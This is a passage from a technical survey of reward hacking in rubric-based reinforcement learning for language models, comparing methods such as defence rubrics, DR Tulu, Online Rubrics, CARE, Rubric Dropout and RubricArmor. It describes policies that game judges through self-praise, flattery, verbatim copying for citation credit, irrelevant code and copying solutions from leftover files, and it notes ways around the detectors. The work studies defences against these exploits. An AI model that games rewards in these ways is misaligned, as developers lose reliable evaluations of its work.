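An answer can also satisfy a prohibition by leaving out the relevant material. The insulin rubric gives 7 points for instructions on safety monitoring and deducts 8 for fabricated clinical information. Suppose a policy that attempts these instructions has a 60 per cent chance of earning the 7 points and a 60 per cent chance of fabricating something. The attempt is worth 0.6 × 7 − 0.6 × 8 = −0.6 points on average, so the policy learns to omit the instructions. This may be better than inventing them, but the patient still doesn't learn how to monitor her blood sugar. A heavier penalty would strengthen the incentive to omit them, whereas a larger reward for correct instructions would encourage the policy to get them right.

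Finally, a rule can forbid something legitimate. If a user who drinks heavily asks for the maximum dose of paracetamol, a good answer warns about liver damage. The user didn't request this warning, so a judge that applied the universal requirement literally might call it excessive. The criterion should state such exceptions, as "risky actions without permission" does. *When the Critic Falls Behind* also lets the judge return "not applicable" when a rule doesn't fit the task.

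The first AdvancedIF rule has several of these faults. "Weird artifacts" is vague, and "very verbose self-evaluation" may not cover the short boasts that prompted the rule. A better version, which nobody has tested, would be: "The answer contains a sentence claiming that the answer is correct, complete or in line with the instructions, and the user did not ask for such a check."

| Answer | Original wording | Improved wording |
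|---|---|---|
| Ends with a one-line claim to be perfect | Unclear | Violation |
| Explains after each joke how it meets the request | Violation | Violation |
| Confirms that its arithmetic is correct, as the user asked | Possible violation | No violation |
| Has an unusual layout | Possible violation | No violation |
| Is blank | No violation | No violation |

The improved wording makes the first four cases easier to judge, but other criteria are still needed for the blank answer. The new wording also no longer covers a policy that prints its jokes four times without praising them, so repeated drafts would need a separate criterion.

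## Negative criteria added after an exploit is seen

Few developers would think to forbid printing the same jokes four times before seeing a policy do it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* that criteria written in advance can't cover every unexpected behaviour, so some faults are found only when the policy produces them.

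Their example is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky, and two answers earn them. One adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about how calcium carbonate dissolves, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues regard the first addition as a fault and the second as a strength, but the rubric has no criterion for either. The second addition is in fact false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A rubric writer that learns criteria from answers could accept this mistake and make it a criterion.

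*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins and presents this as a complement to fixes made during training.

### From a suspicious answer to a new criterion

Methods that add criteria in response to observed exploits share a basic cycle. The developer samples answers from a policy in training, finds those that received too much reward, and writes a criterion that describes the fault. The judge then rescores answers with the new criterion. The developer keeps the criterion if it separates faulty answers from sound ones, and otherwise rewrites or drops it.

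Finding the undeserved reward is the hardest part, because a developer can't detect it from the reward alone. Yang and colleagues grade the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. They track the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge rejects, which shows a developer where to look. But both judges apply the same rubric, so this comparison can miss a fault that no criterion mentions.

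Searching for telltale phrases takes less compute. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The researchers flagged such claims with keywords, then had Qwen3-32B grade the flagged answers again and quote the text that supported each score. Requiring quotations makes it harder for an unsupported claim to earn credit, but the keyword search can only find exploits that somebody has already noticed.

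Developers can also look for exploits by reading answers with unusually high rewards, as Huang and colleagues did between stages of training, or by comparing several answers to the same prompt. *DR Tulu* and Online Rubrics automate this comparison and repeat it at every training step.

### A defence rubric between training stages

Huang and colleagues saw reward hacking mainly in their first training runs, which focused on a few abilities. The policy quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without giving better answers. The researchers searched the recorded answers for those with unusually high rewards and sorted the exploits into recurring patterns. They then wrote a defence rubric based on these patterns and added it to every later stage of training.

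The published version looks for two faults, praise of the user's question at the start of an answer and praise of the answer itself. A language model checks for them in a fixed order:

1. It isolates the first sentence, which ends at the first full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or line break.
2. It marks opening praise as present if that sentence is about the user's question and also praises it.
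3. It scans the whole text for self-praise, which may be a sentence that calls the response good, a note about how complete it is or a bold label followed by a compliment.
4. It returns a yes or no for each fault and copies out the offending text.

An answer with either fault scores zero, so the defence rubric acts as a veto. The instructions include examples of what should not count as a fault. "This is a great question" counts as opening praise, but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not, because it praises the field rather than the question.

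These instructions are good because they describe visible features and a developer can check the copied text, but they are easy to get around. An answer that begins "Hello! What a great question" passes the first test because its first sentence is "Hello!" The rule can also penalise honest answers. If a teacher asks whether an exam question is any good, the reply "Yes, this is a good question" would score zero.

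Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric made training more stable. They could train for longer with it, whereas sudden jumps in reward had previously made it pointless to continue. But they give no measurements of this and no comparison with a run without the rubric. The later stages also used different tasks and criteria, which could have made training more stable even without the rubric.

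Neither the system's overall gain nor its losses on some tests show whether the defence rubric works. The trained model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 83.6 to 81.7. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found it worse than the original model on IFEval and the similar IFBench, though better on the general benchmark Arena-Hard. The mixture of training tasks is a more likely cause of these losses than the rubric, since Huang and colleagues saw a 5.9-point drop on IFEval in a separate run that trained only on creativity and empathy. A more direct test would count how often answers include flattery or self-praise, with and without the defence rubric.

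### DR Tulu, a rubric that changes during training

Waiting until the end of a stage gives an exploit time to spread. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) instead revise the rubric at every step. The team, mainly from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), released its model in November 2025. The paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*.

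DR Tulu is a research agent with 8 billion parameters. It searches the web and scientific papers, reads what it finds and writes a long answer with citations. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 examples of such work and then trained it with GRPO on about 9,000 questions, as follows:

1. Before training, a program searches for material on each question, and a language model turns the top results into criteria. These persistent criteria stay in the rubric throughout. About 4,000 of the questions come from Gunjal and colleagues' data and start with the rubrics supplied there.
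2. At each training step, the policy researches and answers 32 questions, eight times each.
3. For each question, GPT-4.1 reads the eight answers, the searches behind them and the existing criteria. It writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or newly found facts that the rubric overlooks, and negative ones penalise faults such as reward hacking.
4. GPT-4.1-mini gives each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion, old and new. A weighted sum like HealthBench's gives the reward for the rubric, and GRPO updates the policy.
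5. The program discards any added criterion on which all eight answers scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps the top five for the next time that question comes up.

The rubric writer's instructions are stricter than those that produced Gunjal and colleagues' pitfalls. A negative criterion must describe an active mistake, such as confusing correlation with causation, not just the absence of something good. The writer must not produce both a positive and a negative version of the same point, and it may return nothing if the rubric already covers everything.

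Keeping a separate rubric for each question makes it slow to penalise an exploit that works on many questions. The main run went through the questions 14.5 times in 4,000 steps, so each question came up about once every 276 steps. A new criterion affects the reward at once, but only for its own question, which then doesn't come up again for about 276 steps. If the policy learns a trick that works on all 9,000 questions, GPT-4.1 has to identify it separately for each one. Huang and colleagues' defence rubric is much cruder, but it applies to every relevant prompt as soon as the researchers add it.

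#### Copying to earn citation rewards

The main example of an exploit in *DR Tulu* is copying retrieved text word for word. It raises a second reward, which Shao and colleagues give for citations:

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,V$$

Here *V* is the share of citations that point to a passage the policy retrieved. For each claim in the answer, a judge decides whether the cited passage is relevant and how fully it supports the claim. A formula combines the two verdicts into a number from 0 to 1, and *F* is the average of these numbers.

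A policy that copies a sentence from a source and cites that source gets full marks on both parts of the citation reward, because the cited passage contains the claim word for word. An answer made up entirely of such sentences gets a citation reward of 1.0, even though the policy has not explained or connected anything. A negative criterion against verbatim copying can offset this gain by lowering the rubric reward, if the penalty is large enough.

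Shao and colleagues give this as an example of behaviour that negative criteria can identify and suppress, but they don't report how much copying occurred with and without the criterion. A developer could also change the citation reward, for example by giving no credit for long runs of copied words, which code can detect.

#### What the ablations separate

On four benchmarks of long answers, including HealthBench, the fine-tuned model's average score rose 11.7 points, from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. This gain includes the effects of the persistent criteria, the added criteria, the other rewards and 4,000 training steps.

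Shao and colleagues tested several of these parts separately. In one experiment, they trained an earlier version of the model for 500 steps without adding any criteria during training. Its average rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with rubrics based on searches, but only to 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote from memory, so searching for the facts first seems to help slightly. In another experiment, they continued training from one checkpoint with and without the citation reward. The average was 60.6 with the reward and 61.2 without it, so the reward wasn't responsible for the improvement, at least at that stage.

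The most relevant experiment compared training on persistent criteria alone with training on persistent and added criteria. Without the added criteria, the average was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened over 2,500 steps. This supports changing the rubric during training. But the added criteria included both positive and negative ones, and the researchers attribute the widening gap to new knowledge the policy found, which positive criteria would capture. They did not train a policy with only positive or only negative added criteria.

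The only evidence specific to negative criteria comes from a small demonstration. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. Qwen3-8B had no search tools, and the rubric started with one criterion, that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the technique. Some answers unexpectedly contained Python code instead of a survey. One loaded an imaginary file of survey data and ended with the claim that the code created the survey.

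In the run that allowed new criteria, the rubric writer added a penalty for irrelevant code, and fewer answers contained code as training went on. Code was more common in the run that used only the original criterion. This shows the cycle working as intended, but the evidence comes from one question, with one run of each kind. The first run may also have gained positive criteria, and any criterion that rewards a proper survey also discourages code.

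The code may also not have been an exploit. The original criterion didn't reward it, and Shao and colleagues describe it as a known habit of Qwen models. A small penalty can remove a habit that brings no reward, but one that brings a lot is harder to remove because the penalty has to outweigh the gain.

### Online Rubrics, comparison with an earlier policy

Rezaei and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI, also add criteria at every step, but they give their rubric writer two answers at a time. One comes from the current policy, and the other comes from either the reference policy (the original model before training) or the policy from one step earlier.

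For each prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini compares eight such pairs and turns the differences into criteria. A second call merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. The method adds these to a rubric people wrote beforehand, and GPT-4.1-mini applies the whole list. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on 1,500 everyday prompts and, in a separate run, on 1,864 science and mathematics prompts.

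In theory, comparing the policy's current answers with those of the reference policy (the original model) should expose exploits better than comparing them with its answers from one step ago. If the policy learned a trick 200 steps ago, the trick appears in both its current and previous answers, so comparing them won't reveal it. The original model never learned the trick, so the difference should stand out.

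#### Why missing criteria matter

Rezaei and colleagues support their method with a short proof. Suppose an ideal rubric contains the criteria in the actual rubric and some missing ones with weights *w*₁ to *w*ₘ. Let *g*₍ideal₎ be the average change that the ideal rubric would make to the policy in one update, and *g*₍actual₎ the change that the actual rubric makes. Then

$$\lVert g_{\text{ideal}} - g_{\text{actual}} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i|$$

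The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to changes in its parameters θ. The sum is the total weight of the missing criteria. The limit on how far an update can go in the wrong direction rises with this weight, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit.

The result is only an upper limit on the error, which may be far smaller. It also assumes that each added criterion belongs in the ideal rubric and has the right weight. For example, a criterion that wrongly rewards calling the limewater test specific to carbon dioxide would make the updates worse.

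#### Few of the new criteria concern exploits

o3-mini is instructed to look for reward hacking, including answers that switch languages in a way that might confuse the judge. The instructions also require every new criterion to have a positive weight, so the rubric addresses an exploit by rewarding answers that avoid it, as in "The response avoids over-specification and over-enumeration." *QUBRIC* (2026) likewise compares a teacher model's answer with the policy's and turns flaws in the worse answer into criteria for correct behaviour.

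Under GRPO, the positive sign makes little difference by itself. It matters more that few of the criteria concern exploits. Rezaei and colleagues sorted the changes to their rubrics by theme, and the theme that includes resistance to gaming accounts for 7.7 per cent.

One published example concerns the synthesis of a chemical from glyoxal. The human rubric has 51 positive points, and comparison with the reference policy added 13 criteria worth another 43. Only two of these, one requiring a consistent language and the other a concise answer, look like defences against exploits, and together they are worth 6 points. Most of the rest reward additional material, such as reaction temperatures, purification steps and advice on larger-scale production. That could encourage the long, inclusive answers that Mahmoud and colleagues found in their own trained policy.

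#### Results

The table gives win rates on the general benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard after training on everyday prompts, and accuracy on GPQA-Diamond after training on scientific prompts. All figures are percentages.

| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
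| Human-written rubric | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| With fixed universal requirements | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| With criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| With comparison to the reference policy | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
| With comparison to the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Extracting criteria by comparing pairs of answers gave better results on every measure in the table than extracting them from one answer at a time. This is probably because a model can identify differences between two answers more easily than flaws in one.

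On AlpacaEval, training on the human rubric raised the ordinary win rate by 16.4 points but left the length-controlled rate almost unchanged, so longer answers could explain nearly all of that gain. Comparing pairs added another 7.6 to 8.6 points to the ordinary rate, but only 2.4 to 3.5 to the length-controlled rate. Viswanathan and colleagues' universal requirements, which were fixed before training, reached a length-controlled rate of 30.3, practically the same as the 30.4 from comparing with the previous policy. On Arena-Hard and GPQA-Diamond, the new criteria did slightly better than the fixed ones.

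The previous policy did slightly better than the reference policy on three of the four measures. These benchmarks measure general quality, so the result doesn't contradict the argument that the reference policy is better at exposing exploits. Rezaei and colleagues did not count how often a known exploit appeared before and after a criterion against it was added. Their results show that adding criteria during training can improve a policy, but not that doing so stops reward hacking.

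### When every answer shares the exploit

The arithmetic of DR Tulu's rule for discarding criteria implies a weakness. This is an inference from the published procedure, as Shao and colleagues don't test for it.

Suppose the rubric writer has added a negative criterion against verbatim copying. If four of the eight answers copy, the criterion's scores have a standard deviation of 0.50, the highest possible. If one or seven copy, it is 0.33. If none or all copy, it is zero, so the program discards the criterion whether the policy has stopped copying or copies in every answer.

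The eight answers in a group can also all copy, or all not copy, by chance. If the policy copies in a fraction *p* of its answers and each answer is independent, the program discards the criterion with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

| Share of the policy's answers that copy | Chance that all eight agree |
|---|---|
| 2% | 85% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 98% | 85% |

The criterion is safe while the exploit is common but not universal. Once training has reduced copying to 10 per cent of answers, there is a 43 per cent chance of losing the criterion each time the question comes up, even though the exploit remains.

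Ranking criteria by standard deviation also ignores how serious a fault is. A fabricated source in one answer out of eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33, while a layout difference that splits the group evenly gives 0.50. Five such trivial criteria would fill all the places and exclude the one against fabrication.

#### An exploit in all eight answers

When every answer copies, the rubric writer may not write a criterion against copying, because it is instructed to leave out anything that applies equally to every answer. If it does write one, the program discards it. This does no immediate harm, because an equal penalty on all eight answers would cancel out. Training can discourage an exploit only when the policy sometimes answers without it.

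Online Rubrics can reveal an exploit that all the current policy's answers share, because it compares them with the reference policy's answers. But it still computes advantages among the current policy's answers, so adding the right criterion may have no effect until one of those answers avoids the exploit.

Suppose the policy copies in 99 per cent of its answers. A group of eight then contains at least one clean answer about 8 per cent of the time. If the criterion is in force and nothing else differs, a single clean answer receives an advantage of +2.6 and the other seven receive −0.4, which strongly discourages copying. If the program has discarded the criterion, the clean answer gets no reward for being clean and misses any reward that copying would have brought. The rubric writer could still notice the difference and write the criterion again in the same step, but this depends on one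 model reading eight long answers carefully.

A whole rubric can lose its variance in the same way. In *OPD Before RL*, after 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the rubric gave all eight answers full credit in 41.2 per cent of groups, so only other parts of the reward, such as a length penalty, could separate them. If the judge gives full credit to unsupported claims, a new criterion against those claims restores a difference only in groups where some answers make them and others don't.

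#### An exploit that has disappeared

When no answer copies, the criterion appears to have worked, and the program discards it to avoid checking it. If the citation reward still favours copying, the policy has the same incentive as before and may relearn to copy. The rubric writer can restore the criterion, but only after copying has returned and only if it detects this.

Something similar happened when Shao and colleagues switched off DR Tulu's citation reward after 650 steps. They did so because the reward had stopped improving results and was slowing training. The model did just as well without it at first, but citation performance later fell, and they switched the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000. This was a reward for good behaviour rather than a penalty for an exploit, but it shows that a policy can lose behaviour it learned from a reward after the reward stops.

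A developer could reduce both risks with little extra work. The program can record the average score on a negative criterion as well as its standard deviation, which shows whether the fault has disappeared or now appears in every answer. It can also keep serious negative criteria permanently, as it already does with the persistent ones, and apply them to other questions where the same exploit would work. If every answer already contains the exploit, the developer needs some answers without it for comparison. The developer could get these by resuming training from an earlier checkpoint with the new criterion in place, or by adding a few of that checkpoint's answers to each group. The second option requires a change to GRPO, which normally assumes that the policy being trained generated all the answers.

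## Do added penalties stop the exploits?

### Deducting points or vetoing the answer

A developer who has written a criterion against an exploit must decide how heavily to penalise a violation. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.60, and an exploit raises the score to 0.80 with undeserved credit. A deduction of 0.10 leaves 0.70, which is still higher than the honest score, whereas a veto reduces the score to zero.

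This assumes that the judge notices every violation. Let *s* be the honest score, *g* the undeserved gain, *d* the deduction and *q* the share of violations that the judge notices. On average, the exploit pays when

$$g > q\,d \;\;\text{(deduction)} \qquad (1-q)(s+g) > s \;\;\text{(veto)}$$

Even a deduction of 0.30 discourages this exploit only if the judge detects more than two thirds of the violations. The veto works if the judge detects more than a quarter of them, but it still fails against an exploit that the judge rarely detects.

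Vetoes do more harm when the judge wrongly flags an honest answer. For example, in a GRPO group of four honest answers that score 0.80, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.40, the judge might mistakenly report the exploit in the best one.

| Penalty | Reward of the best answer | Its advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarm | 0.80 | +1.4 |
| Deduction of 0.10 | 0.70 | +1.1 |
| Veto | 0 | −1.6 |

After the deduction, training still reinforces the best answer. After the veto, it discourages that answer more than any other in the group.

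Vetoes are therefore safest for faults that code can detect. In *Maco-RL* (2026), which trains AI agents on a mixture of tasks, penalties for invalid tool calls were too light and contributed to repeated reward collapses in one environment. The researchers started ending the attempt with zero reward whenever an agent made a malformed call. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270, though they had also strengthened other checks and shortened the attempts.

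### CARE, a veto guided by a reference answer

A more direct test comes from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Meituan. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, start with about 9,000 prompts and checklists from Viswanathan and colleagues' data. GPT-4.1 reads each prompt and its rubric and writes a reference answer. The researchers keep only answers that two other models approve, and human reviewers accepted 199 of 200 sampled answers. Training then repeats four steps:

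1. The policy writes 16 answers to a prompt. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judges them, and the basic reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets.
2. The same judge compares the top-scoring answer with the reference. For each criterion it marked as met, it decides whether the answer meets the criterion in substance or exploits its wording.
3. If it finds an exploit, it rewrites the exploited criterion or adds a new one. Either way, the criterion gets the label "Resist", and any answer that violates it scores zero.
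4. If it finds no exploit, it looks for the largest difference in quality between the two answers and turns it into an ordinary criterion. The difference can favour either answer.

In one example, a user asks for a sports broadcast script, but the rubric requires only that the output be a script, and the policy returns Python code. Comparison with a reference written for a commentator makes the mistake obvious, and the judge adds a Resist criterion requiring "a sports broadcast or announcement script, not a programming script".

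The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base with CARE and with several alternatives. FollowBench here measures how often an answer meets all the constraints in an instruction. All scores are percentages.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard 2.0 | InFoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.5 | 74.8 | 38.8 |
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric with universal criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
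| Online Rubrics | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| Exploit repair only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Exploit repair only, no veto | 3.4 | 80.8 | 63.4 |
| Exploit repair only, no reference answer | 4.4 | 77.4 | 59.3 |
| Quality differences only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| CARE | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

CARE did best on every test, and it beat the fixed rubric with three other starting models. Removing the veto, so that Resist criteria entered the average like any others, lowered scores by only 1 to 2 points. Removing the reference answer lowered scores more on two of the three tests. Exploit repair then did worse than the fixed rubric on InFoBench and FollowBench, probably because the judge vetoed honest answers.

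Most of the gain on Arena-Hard, however, came from the branch that looks for differences in quality and adds no vetoes. The evidence for penalties comes more from how win rates changed during training. Gemini 3 Pro periodically compared the policies' answers to 300 prompts with GPT-4.1's. With the fixed rubric, the win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. With universal criteria, it began to fall after about step 220. With only the search for quality differences, it rose quickly, then declined from about step 200. With only exploit repair, it stayed fairly steady at a lower level. Only the full method kept improving for all 300 steps.

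That improvement seems real. In three repeat runs, CARE's win rate rose from 24 per cent at step 100 to 45 per cent at step 300. CARE trains on GPT-4.1's references, so comparing its answers with GPT-4.1's favours it, but its win rate against a model that played no part in training also rose, from 16 per cent before training to 69 per cent. Each training step took 41 per cent longer than with a fixed rubric.

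None of these figures measures how often exploits occurred, and Li and colleagues don't report how often Python scripts or mixed-language answers appeared before and after the new criteria were added. The vetoes also had little time to work. Each prompt came up about three times in 300 steps, and the researchers explain that a revised rubric affects training only when its prompt next comes up, roughly 94 steps later. Most prompts therefore had about two revisions that could influence the policy.

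### Can the judge recognise an exploit?

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed all the decisions behind CARE's vetoes to check whether the vetoes were justified, and people reviewed a sample of 200. The figures are percentages.

| Review of the detected exploits | With reference answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agree | 95.2 | 65.3 |
| The models disagree with each other | 0.5 | 17.1 |
| Both models reject the detection | 4.3 | 17.6 |
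| People agree | 99.1 | 67.1 |

A reference answer clearly makes false alarms rarer. These categories do not show how many exploits the judge missed, which may be the larger problem. CARE instructs the judge to treat repetition and self-praise as exploits, but not a difference in length alone. Excluding length protects thorough answers, but it could also let through the gradual growth in length that Mahmoud and colleagues saw in their trained policy.

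In CARE, the judge that was fooled also writes the correction, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct reviews its own verdicts. The reference helps it find a fault only when the two answers differ on that point, so it doesn't help when both contain the same false claim. The same model also has to apply the new veto, which has no effect if the model still can't recognise the fault, however well the veto describes the exploit.

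The judge can also detect an exploit correctly but write a bad rule against it. When the policy mixed Chinese characters into a reply to an Arabic prompt, the judge added a criterion requiring only Arabic and no "unauthorized code-switching". Applied strictly, that criterion would give zero to an honest answer that includes the English name of a medicine.

More capable models also disagree about what counts as an exploit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 169 tasks that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. One requires the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents contain no such number. A model-written rubric gave full credit for 0.0 per cent, on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer written to exploit the rubric scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer explaining the lack of evidence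 scored 36.

Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of these tasks. Claude Opus 5 then tried to exploit the rubrics, and a checker compared its answers with a list of permitted and prohibited claims. An exploit succeeded if the answer violated the list and scored at least as high as the honest one. The success rate ranged from 8 to 26 per cent, depending on which model wrote the rubric.

The researchers then took one model's rubrics for 45 hard tasks and changed only the checker's configuration. With the same answers and scores, the success rate was 33, 76 or 67 per cent. The two stricter configurations flagged everything the most lenient one did, and much more. A developer who used such a checker to trigger vetoes would train quite different policies depending on the configuration. Telling the rubric writers to guard against unsupported claims did not close the gap either.

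### When criteria accumulate

Each new veto gives the judge another chance to reject an honest answer. If ten vetoes each wrongly rejected 2 per cent of honest answers, and the errors were independent, about 18 per cent of honest answers would score zero. If each veto were instead a 0.10 deduction, the same errors would lower the average score of honest answers by only 0.02.

Conflicting vetoes are worse. If one requires the answer to be entirely in Arabic and another requires the medicine's English name, every answer scores zero and the prompt gives GRPO no training signal. If each violation deducted points instead, the other criteria could still separate good answers from bad ones.

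Li and colleagues try to limit this by rewriting exploited criteria, but their instructions also require the judge to keep every criterion it does not change. Their experiment visits each prompt only about three times, so it hardly tests what happens after dozens of revisions. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) rewrites rubrics during training and keeps them at about five criteria. The share of criteria that state a concrete expected value rises from 10 to 18 per cent during training. That should make the rubrics easier to judge, but it doesn't show that they are harder to exploit.

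*EvoRubric* (2026) screens new criteria for factual errors, unsupported demands and overlap. It also retires a criterion once every answer shows the desired behaviour. If every answer shares the exploit, *EvoRubric* keeps the criterion, whereas DR Tulu's rule would discard it. The policy may relearn the exploit once the penalty is gone. Shan and Shao warn more generally that updating the rubric and the policy together risks feedback loops, in which the criteria drift and the policy comes to depend on one evaluator.

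### Rubric Dropout, a changing selection of criteria

Yang and colleagues' Rubric Dropout removes a random part of the rubric from the sum at each step, and it doesn't require anyone to identify an exploit. Many training rubrics contain generic criteria, such as that an answer should be well organised. A policy can satisfy that criterion on thousands of prompts by starting every answer with a bulleted summary. Dropout makes the credit for this less reliable because the criterion is sometimes left out of the sum.

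The method always keeps at least three criteria and needs no extra calls, because the judge still grades the whole rubric. If *u* is an answer's lead over its group's average with the full rubric, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, then dropping each criterion with probability *f* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[u_{\text{drop}}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{Var}[u_{\text{drop}}] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

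Here *w*ₖ is a criterion's weight and *δ*ₖ is the answer's verdict minus the group's average verdict. If one answer leads by 1 point on a single criterion and another leads by 0.1 points on each of ten, both keep an average lead of 0.5 when *f* = 0.5, but the lead's standard deviation is 0.50 for the first answer and 0.16 for the second. The signal is therefore steadier for broad improvement than for one trick. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition and do not claim to have established the mechanism.

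They tested policies of three sizes on HealthBench Hard and on ResearchQA. The stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave these average scores between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
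| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

At least one dropout rate helped in every row. The gains in science are fairly convincing, but those in medicine could be due to chance. A repeat of the 4-billion-parameter medical run with half the criteria dropped scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, no better than without dropout. Nearly all the other settings were run only once.

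The gap between the judges also narrowed in most cases. Without dropout, the training judge scored the 8-billion-parameter science policy's answers 37.2 points higher than the stronger judge did. With half the criteria removed, the gap was 29.5 points. In medicine, the gap shrank only from 40.3 to 38.4, so most of the undeserved credit remained. Even with dropout, the science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it.

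Dropout works less well when criteria repeat each other, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick while another is missing. If three criteria test for the same thing, dropping each with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparison. The 2.8-point gain depends on the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter medical runs. In the earlier pair of runs, Block Dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

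Dropping too many criteria or choosing them differently can lower the score. Removing 60 per cent lowered the 8-billion-parameter medical score to 27.7. Giving more weight to criteria on which the answers varied most lowered it to 27.0, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria. If vetoes are also dropped at random, a policy could be rewarded for a dangerous exploit whenever the criterion against it is missing, so a developer combining the two methods should keep every veto in force.

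### RubricArmor, repairs before training

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind Rubric Dropout) searches for exploits before the policy can learn them. A model writes a complete answer that meets every criterion but fails the task. One such answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, an error the rubric doesn't check for.

The attack succeeds only if the judge awards full marks and a separate quality check, which does not see the rubric, confirms that the fault seriously harms the answer. Another call to the model then makes the smallest repair it can to the rubric. The method accepts the repair if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer confirms that the other valid criteria are intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted repair.

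The researchers measured how often the rubrics ranked the better of two answers higher, averaged over nine sets of comparisons:

| Method of writing the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1% |
| Describing possible faults, without writing an answer | 71.7% |
| Writing answers without deliberate faults | 72.8% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 74.0% |
| RubricArmor | 77.1% |

Asking a model to imagine faults helped much less than having it write a bad answer that actually passed the rubric. The repairs did more than lengthen the rubrics, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.36 to 4.66.

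They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts, and RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.9 to 33.6 per cent, compared with 31.9 per cent for rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*. *Chasing the Tail* was slightly ahead on the ordinary win rate, at 40.0 per cent to 39.6. The researchers see the results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, because RubricArmor's gains do not depend on longer answers.

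The training was probably too short to test this properly. Three passes through 2,000 prompts, in batches of 128, amount to about 47 updates. In the CARE and Rubric Dropout experiments, performance with an unmodified reward started to decline only after about 100 to 240 steps. The same model also tries to exploit the rubric, checks the fault and writes the repair, so a fault it can't recognise can remain after every round.

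Sometimes a developer can remove the opportunity for an exploit. *Maco-RL* found that, in an early training run, coding agents had copied solutions from leftover files and caches in 12 per cent of attempts on one set of tasks, and in 43 per cent of the attempts that earned a reward. The researchers removed these sources and protected the test files. Removing the sources is more reliable than asking a judge to spot copied code, but exploits of rubrics for written answers can rarely be prevented so simply.

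### Does the policy find another exploit?

There is no direct evidence that policies trained on rubric rewards replace a penalised exploit with a new one or disguise the old one. The experiments with CARE, DR Tulu and Online Rubrics do not record what replaces a penalised exploit. Mahmoud and colleagues list targeted negative criteria as a next step for their work. The late decline under CARE's universal criteria could equally come from new exploits or from old ones that those criteria never covered.

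The closest evidence comes from simulated laws and regulations. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 environments in which Qwen3-30B-A3B proposes strategies and is rewarded for their results. Some environments use historical regulations with later corrections removed. Whenever the model exploits a loophole, the system writes a rule against that strategy and adds it to the prompt. A strategy that breaks one of these rules gets zero reward, as it would under a veto.

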